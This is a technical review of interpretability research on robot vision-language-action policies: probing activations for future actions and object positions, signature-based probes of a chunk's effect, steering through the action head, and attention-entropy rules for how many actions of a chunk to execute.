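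An arm speeds up and slows down in regular ways, and neighbouring actions are usually more similar in policies that output joint positions than in those that output displacements. Researchers therefore need to estimate from the data how well a later action can be predicted without the activation. They can fit this baseline using the present action and the robot's present state, then add the activation and measure how much the prediction improves. If R² rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the activation accounts for a quarter of the variance that the baseline left unexplained. Some studies also give the probe the planned actions, to test whether the activation adds information beyond the plan.

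Two other controls are common, though neither removes this confound. The first is to test the probe on whole episodes held out from training. Neighbouring frames of one episode are almost identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies of the training data in the test set.

The second control trains the same probe on shuffled labels. If it still scores well, the probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. But shuffling individual frames destroys the smoothness of the labels over time, so a low score on shuffled labels doesn't rule out smoothness as the reason for a high score on the real ones. Exchanging labels between whole episodes of the same task would keep them smooth. A probe that did almost as well on the exchanged labels would have learned the usual course of the task rather than the plan for one episode.

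### Slots trained for half a second, one second and two

*PonderPounce-WM* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest robot equivalent of the full table. Its policy has two models. Ponder, a nine-billion-parameter multimodal language model, processes the history of the episode once a second and condenses it into the activation of one token, which they call cognition. Pounce, a version of π0.5, generates actions from this activation and the current observation. Jung and colleagues added three more tokens to Ponder and trained each to predict how the features of the camera image would change over a fixed period (0.5, 1 or 2 seconds in simulation).

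They then fitted a separate ridge probe to each of these slots for that slot's horizon, using 192 held-out episodes and splitting the data by episode. They also fitted probes to cognition. They scored the probes with a version of $R^2$ whose baseline predicts no change, so the similarity between the present and the next second does not raise a probe's score.

| Activation | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
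| Slot trained for that horizon | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Cognition, from a model trained with the slots | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Cognition, from a model trained without them | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The values rise from left to right because the scene changes more in two seconds than in half a second, so a baseline that predicts no change does worse and leaves more error for the probe to reduce. The rise doesn't mean that the distant future is easier to predict.

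Jung and colleagues also report that a slot's probe gets worse as the target moves away from the slot's own horizon. They give no figures for the decline, so it isn't clear how sharply the slots differ. They also chose the horizons themselves. The result shows that a transformer can keep information about different future moments on different tokens if its training requires it, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary chunked policy, trained only on actions, does the same.

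They also tested how precise the timing was. They compared the change that a cognition probe predicted for one second ahead with the true change and with the change at a moment one or two queries away in the same episode. The prediction was closer to the true change 69% of the time, against 63% without the future slots and 51% for a guess of no change. Cognition therefore contains information about the next second, but often not enough to distinguish it from a nearby moment. Some of that information comes from memory, since the one-second score fell from 0.34 to 0.21 without the earlier part of the episode.

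Although the slots scored better, passing them to Pounce along with cognition lowered success on 16 simulated tasks from 67.4% to 64.0%. The versions with the best probe scores also did not have the highest success rates.

### Object positions, near and far

Two other groups predicted where objects would be at several future times, with and without training meant to improve foresight. *AdaPolicy* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to prepare for the chunk after the one it is about to output. The action network produces a chunk together with an updated version of the tokens that describe the situation. A second copy of the network, used only during training, predicts the next chunk from the updated tokens alone. Its errors adjust the main network, so the updated tokens come to contain information about what happens after the current chunk.

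Yang and colleagues averaged the updated tokens and trained a linear probe to predict an object's position in the camera image. They used a block-stacking task from RoboTwin 2.0 with chunks of 32 actions, and ten tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated single-arm benchmark, with chunks of eight. They split the data by episode, with 30 training and 20 test episodes for block stacking. They also removed stretches where the object stood still, because a probe could succeed there by repeating the present position. They fed the network pure noise because partly noised actions would have leaked the correct answer.

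*W2A* (Zhang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy with 16 actions per chunk using both demonstrations and a video-generation model. It divides the policy's 16 action tokens into four groups of four and trains each group to match the video model's internal representation of the corresponding four future frames. A linear probe on the action tokens then predicted the image positions of the gripper and the objects at the present step and 5 and 10 steps later.

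The errors below are in pixels, so lower is better, and each model is compared only with its own baseline.

| Model and task | Steps ahead | Without the extra training | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaPolicy, block stacking | 16 | 11.60 | 8.05 | −31% |
| | 32 | 18.05 | 10.87 | −40% |
| | 48 | 17.62 | 9.44 | −46% |
| AdaPolicy, MetaWorld | 4 | 1.33 | 1.43 | +8% |
| | 8 | 2.32 | 2.35 | +1% |
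| | 12 | 3.16 | 2.88 | −9% |
| | 16 | 3.87 | 3.24 | −16% |
| W2A | 0 | 6.4 | 5.9 | −8% |
| | 5 | 13.7 | 8.2 | −40% |
| | 10 | 23.8 | 13.1 | −45% |

Neither study compares its probes with a prediction from the present position, so the absolute errors are hard to interpret. The differences between versions of a model are more informative. Motion is about equally smooth for both versions, so smoothness alone can't explain why one does better. A generally more accurate representation of the present can't explain it either. W2A's extra training hardly improved the estimate of current positions but nearly halved the error ten steps ahead, and on MetaWorld the near predictions got slightly worse while the far ones improved.

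Yang and colleagues also trained a block-stacking baseline with chunks of 64 actions, which cover the moment 48 steps ahead. Its error at that moment was 15.70 pixels, compared with 17.62 for the ordinary baseline and 9.44 for AdaPolicy, so outputting a longer range of actions doesn't by itself explain AdaPolicy's lower error.

Both studies trained their models on the relevant horizons, W2A more directly. W2A gave each of its four token groups its own four future frames as a target, and the frames 5 and 10 steps ahead fall within the period the groups cover. Yang and colleagues trained on the actions of the next chunk, though not on future object positions. One would therefore hope for an improvement at those distances, but such an improvement doesn't indicate where an ordinary policy keeps this information.

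The probes also can't show where in the chunk the information is, because Yang and colleagues averaged over tokens and Zhang and colleagues report one error per horizon for all the action tokens together. W2A would suit a finer test. If its timing is localised, the tokens for offsets 4 to 7 should predict positions five steps ahead better than the other groups do. Zhang and colleagues did find that the arrangement of the training targets affects performance. Average success on LIBERO was 95.9% with the video model's representations in their proper order, 78.2% with the order scrambled and 84.4% without them. But the scrambling mixed up places in the image as well as moments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

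Yang and colleagues offer a further measurement as evidence that the updated tokens move forward in time. On MetaWorld, they compared these tokens with the ones the network computes from the real observation one chunk later. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.65 without the extra training and 0.94 with it. Part of this rise occurred because the extra training made the tokens for successive moments more alike. With that training, the updated tokens also had a similarity of 0.965 to the current ones, so the current and later tokens must be close to each other. If these averages are typical, the similarity between current and later tokens is at least about 0.82 with the extra training and at most about 0.70 without it.

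### Past frames that added almost nothing

A baseline from the present can completely change a probing result, as *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) found when studying the past rather than the future. The study tested CronusVLA and two sizes of Octo, all VLAs that receive earlier camera images as well as the current one, on 250 pairs of images from recorded robot data. In the smaller Octo model, a ridge probe on the tokens for the previous image predicted that image's content with an $R^2$ of up to 0.40. Shuffled labels gave a score near zero, so by the usual standard the model had a memory of the previous frame.

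A probe that used only the current frame did nearly as well, however, with 0.374 against 0.388 at one layer. Liao and Cao therefore subtracted from the target everything that the current frame could predict linearly,

$$r_{t-1} = s_{t-1} - \hat s_{t-1|t},$$

where $s_{t-1}$ is the content of the previous frame and $\hat s_{t-1|t}$ its prediction from the current one. They trained new probes on the remainder $r_{t-1}$. The best of 81 probe settings scored 0.019. The larger Octo scored 0.015 and CronusVLA −0.011. Almost everything that the first probe had decoded about the past was also visible in the present.

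The same subtraction would work for future actions. Liao and Cao acknowledge that because their target was the previous image, the test could have missed a more abstract memory, such as how far the task has progressed.

They also tested whether the policies use the history. They replaced the history tokens' activations with those from another episode and measured how much the action changed, after subtracting the variation from random sampling. In the smaller Octo, the effect was 0.356 at layer 0, 0.045 at layer 6 and zero at layer 11. Probes could still decode the previous frame from all the later layers, with an $R^2$ above 0.30, so at layer 11 they were decoding information that no longer affected the action.

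In Octo, blacking out the current image raised the effect of replacing the history at layer 0 to 0.481. Liao and Cao compared blur and partial occlusion at layer 4, where neither made a significant difference. They conclude that Octo uses its history only as a fallback, and they found conditions that might trigger this fallback in 3 of the 250 pairs. "Only" seems too strong, since replacing the history at layer 0 also changed the action when the current image was intact. CronusVLA, by contrast, used its history routinely, and the effect fell from 0.050 to 0.036 when the current image was black.

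### Progress through the task

Similarity between demonstrations, like smoothness, might let a probe predict the future without reading a plan. Demonstrations of one task tend to follow the same course, so a feature that encodes the current phase also predicts later events, including those too far ahead for smoothness to help predict.

Such information is easy to find in π0.5. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained probes to predict the fraction of an episode that remains,

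$$\tau_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T},$$

where $T$ is the episode's length and $\tau$ has nothing to do with denoising. A linear probe on the first layer of the language backbone, averaged over tokens, reached an $R^2$ of 0.95. More flexible probes did far better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. Probes could also decode progress from the vision-language model before it had any robot training, although less accurately.

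Demonstrations of different lengths can separate phase from offset. Suppose one lasts 100 steps and another 200, and the gripper closes 60% of the way through each, at steps 60 and 120. An offset feature that means "the gripper closes in 30 steps" should activate at step 30 of the short episode and step 90 of the long one. A phase feature that means "30% of the episode is over" should activate at steps 30 and 60, when the gripper is 30 and 60 steps from closing. If all the demonstrations ran at the same speed, the two features would be indistinguishable, and a probe for offset 30 would succeed on both.

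Despite its high accuracy, the probe was apparently reading progress from the image alone. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the same image, the probe's estimate barely changed, although the robot had made no progress on the new task. They then retrained a probe at layer 10, using examples with swapped instructions labelled as "no progress yet". This probe responded to the instruction, but its $R^2$ on ordinary data was only 0.33, partly because those labels were rough guesses.

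The progress direction also did not steer the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues added enough of it to the activations at layer 0 that the estimate should have moved forward by a fifth of the episode. Probes on all later layers detected no change, and the policy's actions were not close to those the demonstrator took at the later moments. A direction can therefore predict progress almost perfectly without visibly affecting the chunk.

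In a follow-up, *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used the probe as an alarm. The alarm compares the robot's estimated progress with that of an average successful run after the same number of steps, and warns the operator if the robot falls too far behind. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a failing case higher than a successful one, was 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An estimate that only counted steps could not have detected a stalled robot, so the probe must track something about the state of the task. This supports reading it as a phase feature rather than a clock.

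### The same question in language models

Researchers had asked similar questions about language models, which write one token at a time. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal and colleagues took the activation of a single token in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and tried to predict what the model would write two or more tokens later. At some layers, their best method matched the model's later output more than 48% of the time.

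Such a result has two possible explanations. The model may be preparing for later tokens, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) called pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, or the information may be a by-product of predicting the next token, which they called breadcrumbs. They trained models so that errors on later tokens could not shape the computation at earlier ones, which rules out pre-caching in those models. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on an artificial task that rewarded preparation. On ordinary text, the results pointed more towards breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

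Chunked policies differ from language models here because their training error covers every action in the chunk. The network has to prepare for the action at offset 30 to output it. The question of whether information about a future moment is a by-product arises only for moments after the chunk ends.

Yang and colleagues trained a policy to predict the next action chunk as well as the current one, but blocked the next chunk's error from changing the main network. Its success rate on MetaWorld was 67.7%, almost the same as the 67.8% of a policy without next-chunk training. An otherwise identical version without the block reached 69.4%. Their full method reached 81.2%, but it also replaced the second action network with a slowly updated copy of the first, so letting the error through doesn't explain most of that gain on its own. Probing the blocked version would show how much a policy encodes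 about the next chunk when nothing in its training rewards it for doing so.

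## A theory of what a planned chunk will do, and its test

A probe trained on recorded episodes predicts what will happen if the robot carries on as usual. For example, *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali et al., 2025) trained probes to predict how OpenVLA's embedding of the camera image would change over the next 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. At every distance, the best probes on the model's layers outperformed the best probes on the embedding itself. But OpenVLA chooses one action per query, so a prediction 30 steps ahead holds only if the 29 actions still to be chosen follow their usual course.

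Jeong and colleagues instead ask where the mug would end up if the robot executed a particular chunk from its current state. An answer would let a person compare chunks before the robot moves, including chunks the policy did not propose.

Let $y$ be the physical state of the robot and the objects, and let $\psi$ be a quantity that depends on it, such as the height of a mug. Let $F_A(y)$ be the state after the robot executes the whole chunk $A$ from state $y$. A static probe estimates $\psi(y)$, the mug's current height. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained such probes on the robot's present state. Jeong and colleagues want to estimate $\psi(F_A(y))$, the mug's height when the chunk ends, which they call the propagated quantity.

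A static probe has one fixed direction, so it returns the same number whichever chunk a person has in mind. Jeong and colleagues therefore let the direction depend on the chunk:

$$\psi(F_A(y)) \approx x \cdot \gamma(A).$$

Here $x$ is the policy's activation in state $y$ and $\gamma(A)$ is the probe direction for chunk $A$. For a fixed chunk, the probe is still linear in the activation.

### Why the order of the commands matters

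Computing $\gamma(A)$ requires a description of the chunk detailed enough to determine its effect. The total of each command is not enough, as a simplified vehicle from the same paper illustrates. The vehicle has heading $\theta$, speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$, and moves sideways at speed $\theta v$.

Suppose the vehicle starts with heading 0, turns at rate 1 for half a unit of time, and then drives at speed 1 for the other half. Its heading is 0.5 while it drives, so it moves sideways by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it drives first and turns afterwards, its heading is 0 while it drives, so it doesn't move sideways.

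| | Total turning | Total driving | Turning before driving | Driving before turning | Sideways shift from heading 0 | Sideways shift from heading 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn, then drive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Drive, then turn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |

The path signature is a list of numbers that captures this difference. Its first level contains the total of each command over the chunk. Its second level contains an ordered product for every pair of commands. To compute "turning before driving", one multiplies the speed at each moment by the total turning so far and adds up the results:

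$$I_{\omega v} = \int_0^D \left(\int_0^{t} \omega(r)\,dr\right) v(t)\,dt,$$

where $D$ is the duration of the chunk. Higher levels do the same for sequences of three or more commands. Chevyrev and Kormilitzin (2016), in *A Primer on the Signature Method in Machine Learning*, explain that the two ordered products for a pair always add up to the product of the totals. In both rows of the table, that sum is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the order of the commands determines how it divides.

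For a vehicle with sideways position $d$, the position at the end of any chunk is exactly

$$d + \theta I_v + I_{\omega v},$$

where $I_v$ is the total driving. This has the form of the probe. The numbers $(d, \theta, 1)$ describe the present state, and the numbers $(1, I_v, I_{\omega v})$ describe the chunk. The probe direction is (1, 0.5, 0.25) for the chunk that turns first and (1, 0.5, 0) for the one that drives first. The last column of the table also shows that the same chunk has a different effect from a different starting heading.

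Chevyrev and Kormilitzin point out that a signature does not record how fast a path unfolds unless time is one of the path's dimensions. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a clock, a channel that always equals 1. The ordered product "clock before driving" then multiplies the speed at each moment by the time elapsed and sums the results. It is 0.375 if the vehicle drives in the second half of the chunk and 0.125 if it drives in the first. Dividing by the total driving gives the average time of the driving as a fraction of the chunk, 0.75 and 0.25 respectively. The first two levels therefore contain the average timing of each command, but not its value at each offset.

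### Two theorems and their assumptions

The first theorem shows that probes of this kind can exist under certain conditions. For any finite list of quantities and any error tolerance, some finite list of numbers about the state, shared by all the quantities, lets a probe of this form predict each quantity after any permitted chunk to within that tolerance.

The proof resembles a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a sum of powers. *Rough paths, Signatures and the modelling of functions on streams* (Lyons, 2014) describes signature entries as playing a similar role to powers for functions of a path. Each term in the proof's expansion is a signature entry, which depends only on the chunk, multiplied by a coefficient, which depends only on the state. The list of these coefficients is the representation.

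The commands must have limited size and must enter the equations of motion linearly. The dynamics and the quantities must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness in which a power series describes a function around every point. The chunk must also be short. If the expansion stops at level $N$, the error is at most

$$\frac{C\,q^{N+1}}{1-q}, \qquad q = (m+1)\,M\,c_{\max}\,D < 1,$$

where $m$ is the number of command dimensions, $c_{\max}$ is a bound on their size (at least 1), and $C$ and $M$ are constants that depend on the dynamics and the quantities.

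If $q$ is 0.5, stopping at level two guarantees an error below $0.25C$, and stopping at level five guarantees one below about $0.03C$. For a robot with seven command dimensions, level two needs 73 coefficients per quantity and level five needs 37,449. Tightening the guarantee therefore takes many more coefficients, although a real system may need far fewer than the worst case requires.

Contact with objects violates the smoothness assumption. A mug on a table stays still until the gripper touches it and then moves, but an analytic function that is constant over a region is constant everywhere. The theorem also does not imply that training produces a suitable representation. The proof constructs one from the equations of motion, and Jeong and colleagues do not assume that a trained policy's activations match it.

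The second theorem concerns steering. It applies to a policy that picks chunks at random, with probabilities of the form

$$p(A) \propto \mu(A)\,e^{x\cdot \mathrm{Sig}(A)},$$

where $\mu(A)$ is a fixed weight for each chunk and $\mathrm{Sig}(A)$ is its signature. The activation $x$ must have one entry for every signature entry, and the probe must be exact. Adding $\alpha$ times the steering direction to the activation then multiplies each chunk's probability by $e^{\alpha\psi(F_A(y))}$, apart from rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Chunks with a higher outcome become more likely. The average outcome changes at the rate

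$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(F_A(y))] = \mathrm{Var}[\psi(F_A(y))].$$

A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls as $\alpha$ rises.

If a policy chooses the two vehicle chunks with equal probability from heading 0, the average sideways shift is 0.125. With $\alpha=4$, the probability of turning first rises to 73% and the average to 0.18. A larger $\alpha$ brings the average closer to 0.25 but never above it, because steering can only choose among chunks the policy might already produce. Jeong and colleagues ran a larger version with 671 chunks, all of which turn one way and then back. The average shift rose from 0 to 0.134 at $\alpha=4$ and 0.255 at $\alpha=8$, then levelled off at 0.688, the largest shift any chunk could produce.

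The exponential form comes from language models. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) studied the formula that turns a language model's activation into word probabilities. They argue that adding a probe vector directly to an activation usually involves a "type mismatch", because a probe measures activations and belongs to a different space. The steering theorem avoids the mismatch by assuming that its activation and its steering direction both consist of weights on signature entries.

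Trained robot policies don't generally have this form, and Jeong and colleagues present it as a statistical abstraction rather than a description of any architecture. They also leave open how much of the guarantee holds when the probe is approximately right. The theorem does not apply to OpenVLA-OFT, which always outputs the same chunk for the same activation, so the variance is zero and there are no other chunks to make more likely.

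### Two mugs and 32 candidate chunks

Jeong and colleagues nevertheless used OpenVLA-OFT to test whether a trained policy supports similar probing and steering. They chose one LIBERO task, in which the robot must put a white mug on the left plate and a yellow-and-white mug on the right one. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), who developed the model, had it execute all eight actions of each chunk on LIBERO before querying it again. With that setting, the policy receives its next observation at the end of each chunk.

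The policy completed the task from 46 of 50 starting layouts. Jeong and colleagues saved the state every 16 steps, which gave 788 states. From 404 of these, they ran 32 candidate chunks, the policy's own and 31 smooth variations on it, restoring the simulator before each one. The probes used the final-layer activations of all the action tokens, reduced to their main directions of variation, and the first two levels of the signature.

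The full probe is the sum of a static part, which estimates where the mug is now, and a second part, which estimates how far the chunk will move it. On held-out episodes, the second part predicted the change in the mugs' coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.98. An additive probe, in which a given chunk has the same effect in every state, scored 0.80 to 0.95. Its lower scores make physical sense, since raising the arm raises a mug only if the gripper is holding it. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved the scores by at most about 0.03.

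The static part alone estimated the mugs' present heights with $R^2$ values of 0.96 and 0.97, but it predicted their heights after the chunk much less accurately, with values of 0.64 and 0.62. The full probe predicted the later heights with values of 0.95 and 0.96. The table also includes a version, omitted from the main comparison, that estimates the change without using the candidate chunk.

| Position after the chunk | Static part only | With a change estimate that ignores the chunk | With a change estimate that depends on the chunk |
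|---|---|---|---|
| White mug, height | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, height | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Yellow-and-white mug, horizontal ($x$) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The static part assumes the mug won't move, so it is a weak baseline whenever the robot is lifting or lowering something. The middle column adds two fixed directions together, which is equivalent to an ordinary probe with one fixed direction. For the heights, this probe accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement. All the candidates are variations on the policy's own chunk, which the action head computes from these same activations, so the activations already encode roughly what the robot is about to do.

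The candidate chunk matters more for estimating the change. The probe that ignored the chunk scored between 0.66 and 0.91 on the change, and letting the direction depend on the chunk removed between 53% and 79% of the remaining error. In the bottom row of the table, the problem is instead the static part, which estimates that mug's present horizontal position poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.58. A good estimate of the change can't correct that error.

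Jeong and colleagues conclude that the representation encodes what an action will do to the objects, but the results also fit a weaker reading. In the vehicle example, the state gives the probe only the present position and heading, and the prediction is exact because the experimenter supplies the chunk. Likewise, an activation might contain only present facts, such as whether the gripper is holding the mug, and still support an accurate prediction for each candidate chunk. The chunk-dependent probe shows that the activations contain the facts that determine an action's effect, but those facts need not include a forecast of the mug's position.

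### Steering through the action head

The type mismatch returns in a trained network. For each state, the probe gives a weight for every signature entry, which indicates how much the quantity would change if that entry rose. These weights can't be added to an activation, which has different coordinates. Jeong and colleagues converted them by measuring how the head responds. They nudged the activations along each of 32 main directions, reran the head and recorded how the chunk's signature changed. The steering direction is then

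$$u = G^{\top} w,$$

where $w$ contains the probe's weights and $G$ the measured changes in the signature per unit of each nudge. The calculation requires no simulator.

For comparison, they computed the best local direction by executing the nudged chunks in the simulator. They also tried the direction of the static probe and the gradient of the probe with the chunk held fixed, which ignores the head. They tested seven quantities at 20 states each, choosing states where the candidate chunks made the most difference. They kept the physical state fixed and changed the activations by up to 4% of their size in either direction. The table shows the median difference in outcome, in millimetres, between the strongest positive and strongest negative steering.

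| Quantity to increase | Simulator gradient | Probe through the head | Probe without the head | Static probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper height | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.4 | −4.2 |
| White mug height | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 |
| Yellow-and-white mug height | 11.6 | 11.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 |
| White mug's closeness to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's closeness to its plate | 12.4 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
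| Gripper's closeness to the white mug | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Gripper's closeness to the yellow-and-white mug | 9.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

Steering harder along the direction computed through the head consistently raised the quantity at 138 of the 140 states. This direction nearly matched the simulator's, with median cosine similarities between 0.98 and 1.00. Without the head, the probe achieved at most three quarters of the effect. The static direction moved the white mug away from its plate at all 20 states. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the policy may be compensating for a wrongly perceived position, but didn't test this.

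Fixed probe directions worked better for Buurmeijer and colleagues. In π0 and π0-FAST, they took a probe for the average vertical command in the chunk and added its direction to one layer of the vision-language model. The vertical command changed in step with the strength of this addition. The two results are compatible because their probe predicted an action rather than an object's present position, and the rest of the network could still process the change.

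Jeong and colleagues altered the action head's input, so their steering amounts to small changes in the eight actions. The close match with the simulator shows that the probe captured how such changes move the gripper and the mugs, but reveals little about how the earlier layers compute a chunk.

They also steered the robot over six consecutive chunks, recomputing the direction at every query. This test used a single held-out episode, and its maximum steering strength was twice that of the single-chunk test. The distances below are from the gripper to the chosen mug after 2.4 seconds.

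| Mug that defines the direction | Steered away | No steering | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 20 cm | 11.8 cm | 9 cm |
| Yellow-and-white | 29.8 cm | 26.9 cm | 24.1 cm |

Steering towards the other mug bent the robot's path by a few centimetres, but the robot still headed for the white mug, its first target, in every case. Each intervention aimed only at the end of the current chunk, and the small displacements accumulated, so the 2.4-second effect does not mean that the direction encodes an event 2.4 seconds ahead.

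### The end of the chunk and the moments within it

The probe predicts where the mug will be 0.4 seconds after the query, when the chunk ends. A chunk that raises the mug early and one that raises it late have the same target value if the mug finishes at the same height. Their signatures differ, but the probe isn't trained to distinguish them. It can therefore score high even if the activation contains nothing specific to offset 3 or offset 6.

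Steering towards such a target also gives little reason to favour one offset. In LIBERO, each action commands a displacement of the gripper, so moving an extra millimetre upward adds about a millimetre to the final height, whether it happens at offset 0 or offset 7. The direction that raises the gripper most efficiently would probably spread its effect over the whole chunk. Comparing the changes in the eight steered actions would test this.

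The same setup could test the moments within the chunk. From each restored state, a researcher could stop the simulator after one action, then two, and so on up to eight, and fit a separate probe to the mug's position at each point. The theory allows this because a shortened chunk has its own signature. But the targets would be only 0.05 seconds apart, and because the motion is smooth, the results for neighboring moments would be hard to tell apart.

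A longer chunk would separate the moments better, but the theory's guarantee would be less likely to hold. At the same rate, 50 actions last 2.5 seconds, long enough for the robot to close the gripper and then lift the mug. The order of those two commands would determine whether the mug moves, and the signature has an entry for that order. But $q$ grows in proportion to duration, so on the same robot it would be 6.25 times as large as for eight actions. The guarantee would hold for 50 actions only if $q$ were below 0.16 for eight, and Jeong and colleagues did not estimate $q$ for the robot. Their evidence from a trained policy comes from one model and one task, with chunks too short to contain much more than a single movement.

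## How attention changes from the first to the last action of a chunk

A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, and in a policy with one token per action, each timestep in the chunk has its own set of weights. Two groups have used these weights to decide how many actions of a chunk a robot should execute.

In each attention layer, the network computes a vector $q_h$ from action token $h$ and a vector $k_j$ from every token $j$ that it may read. The attention weight of token $h$ on token $j$ is

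$$w_{hj} = \frac{e^{q_h\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q_h\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The weights of one token are positive and add up to 1. In a table of all the weights, row $h$ shows how token $h$ divides its attention. In π0.5, each row has 1,018 entries: 768 for image patches, 200 for the instruction and 50 for the action tokens. Row 10 belongs to the token for the action at offset 10, though that token may also carry information about other actions.

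### From a few tokens to most of the image

Xu and colleagues examined attention in the last denoising pass of π0.5. In layers 9 to 15, the first actions of a chunk attended to a few tokens, mostly from the instruction. Later actions attended more to the image and spread their attention over nearly all of it.

To put a number on the spread, they averaged the weights over each layer's attention heads (parallel attention computations) and added them up over the layers. They then dropped the 50 action columns and rescaled the other 968 entries to add up to 1. The entropy of the resulting row $p_{hj}$ is

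$$E_h = -\sum_j p_{hj}\ln p_{hj}.$$

It is zero if all the attention falls on one token and reaches its maximum, $\ln 968 \approx 6.88$, if every token gets the same share. With only four tokens, the maximum is 1.39:

| Attention on four tokens | Entropy | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 68% |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.33 | 96% |
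| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 100% |

In π0.5, entropy rose with the offset and then levelled off. It rose slowly while the arm approached an object and much faster just before a grasp.

Xu and colleagues also compared the 50 predicted actions with the recorded ones on held-out demonstrations. The error rose steeply as entropy approached 6.5, about 95% of the maximum. The quarter of actions with the highest entropy had a mean squared error 10.4 times that of the rest.

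Attention can be far from uniform even when its entropy is 95% of its maximum. A row that puts 9% of its attention on one image patch and spreads the rest evenly exceeds 95%, although that patch gets about 96 times as much attention as any other token. A late action token on the plateau could therefore still attend much more to the handle of a mug than to anything else.

Offset might explain the link between entropy and error, because both tend to rise along the chunk. *When to Switch* (2026) also reports that errors grow towards the end. The ordinary correlation between entropy and error was 0.187, and the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 0.432. After Xu and colleagues regressed both on offset, a partial correlation of 0.214 remained, so offset doesn't fully explain the link. But entropy accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variance in error. The stage of the task could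 explain some of that relationship, since entropy rises early before a grasp and the actions around a grasp may be harder to predict. A fairer test would compare actions at the same offset and the same stage of the task.

### Stopping at the plateau

Xu and colleagues use the plateau to choose the execution horizon. They smooth the entropies over five actions and look for the first run of five smoothed values that all exceed 95% of the maximum and change by less than 0.01 per step on average. If the run starts at the $j$th action, the robot executes $j+5$ actions. If there is no such run, it executes the whole chunk. For example, a plateau starting at the 13th action gives an execution horizon of 18, about the average on RoboTwin. The robot therefore executes several actions from the plateau, and at least six in total.

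They tested the rule on π0.5 and on X-VLA, a model whose image, instruction and action tokens all pass through the same attention layers.

| Model and tasks | Best fixed horizon tested | Success with that horizon | Success with the entropy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ten RoboTwin tasks | 10 | 61.6% | 62.9% |
| X-VLA, the same ten tasks | 30 | 76.1% | 79.0% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 6 | 94.9% | 97.3% |
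| π0.5, three physical tasks | 30 | 51.7% | 61.7% |

For π0.5 on RoboTwin, the gap is only slightly larger than one standard error, even with 3,000 rollouts per method. The shortest horizon in that comparison was 10, and success fell steadily as the horizon grew, reaching 52.2% at 25. A horizon shorter than 10 might therefore have beaten the rule, although the rule needed fewer queries. On the physical robot, the difference is 37 successes against 31 in 60 trials.

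X-VLA's success rate, by contrast, rose from 43.5% when it executed 15 actions per query to 76.1% when it executed all 30, so its late actions were worth executing. In some of its chunks, entropy rose unevenly without levelling off, and the rule does not shorten those chunks.

### AutoHorizon and attention among the actions

Some months earlier, *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented AutoHorizon, a method that relies on the 50 columns that Xu and colleagues drop. In π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, Wang and colleagues found that action tokens attend strongly to the first and last tokens of the chunk. This attention stays high over a short distance, then falls sharply and levels off. They call the two end tokens "radial action sinks" and regard them as anchors for the actions in between. In their interpretation, a prediction is reliable while attention to an anchor is high,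 but once that attention falls, the model depends more on its own earlier actions and errors compound.

The last step of that argument fits an autoregressive model better than it fits π0.5. π0.5 refines all 50 actions in a chunk together, so it has no finished earlier actions in that chunk to build on.

AutoHorizon averages the action-to-action weights over layers and heads in an early denoising pass, and rescales each row to add up to 1. It sets aside the tenth of rows with the highest entropy. For each row it computes the average position that the token attends to,

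$$\mu_h = \sum_j j\,S_{hj},$$

where $S_{hj}$ is the rescaled weight, and doesn't let this value decrease from one row to the next. It then looks for the first row at which the position advances by less than 0.3. If the positions were 0.8, 1.5, 2.3 and 2.4, the search would stop at 2.4, and rounding down and adding one would give three actions. The method repeats the search from the end of the chunk. If the two counts together cover the chunk, the robot executes all of it, and otherwise it executes the first count.

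With 50-action chunks, AutoHorizon averaged 95.3% success over the four LIBERO suites. A fixed horizon of 10 averaged 94.0%, and executing whole chunks averaged 70.6%. The best fixed horizon for each suite, found by search, averaged 95.0%.

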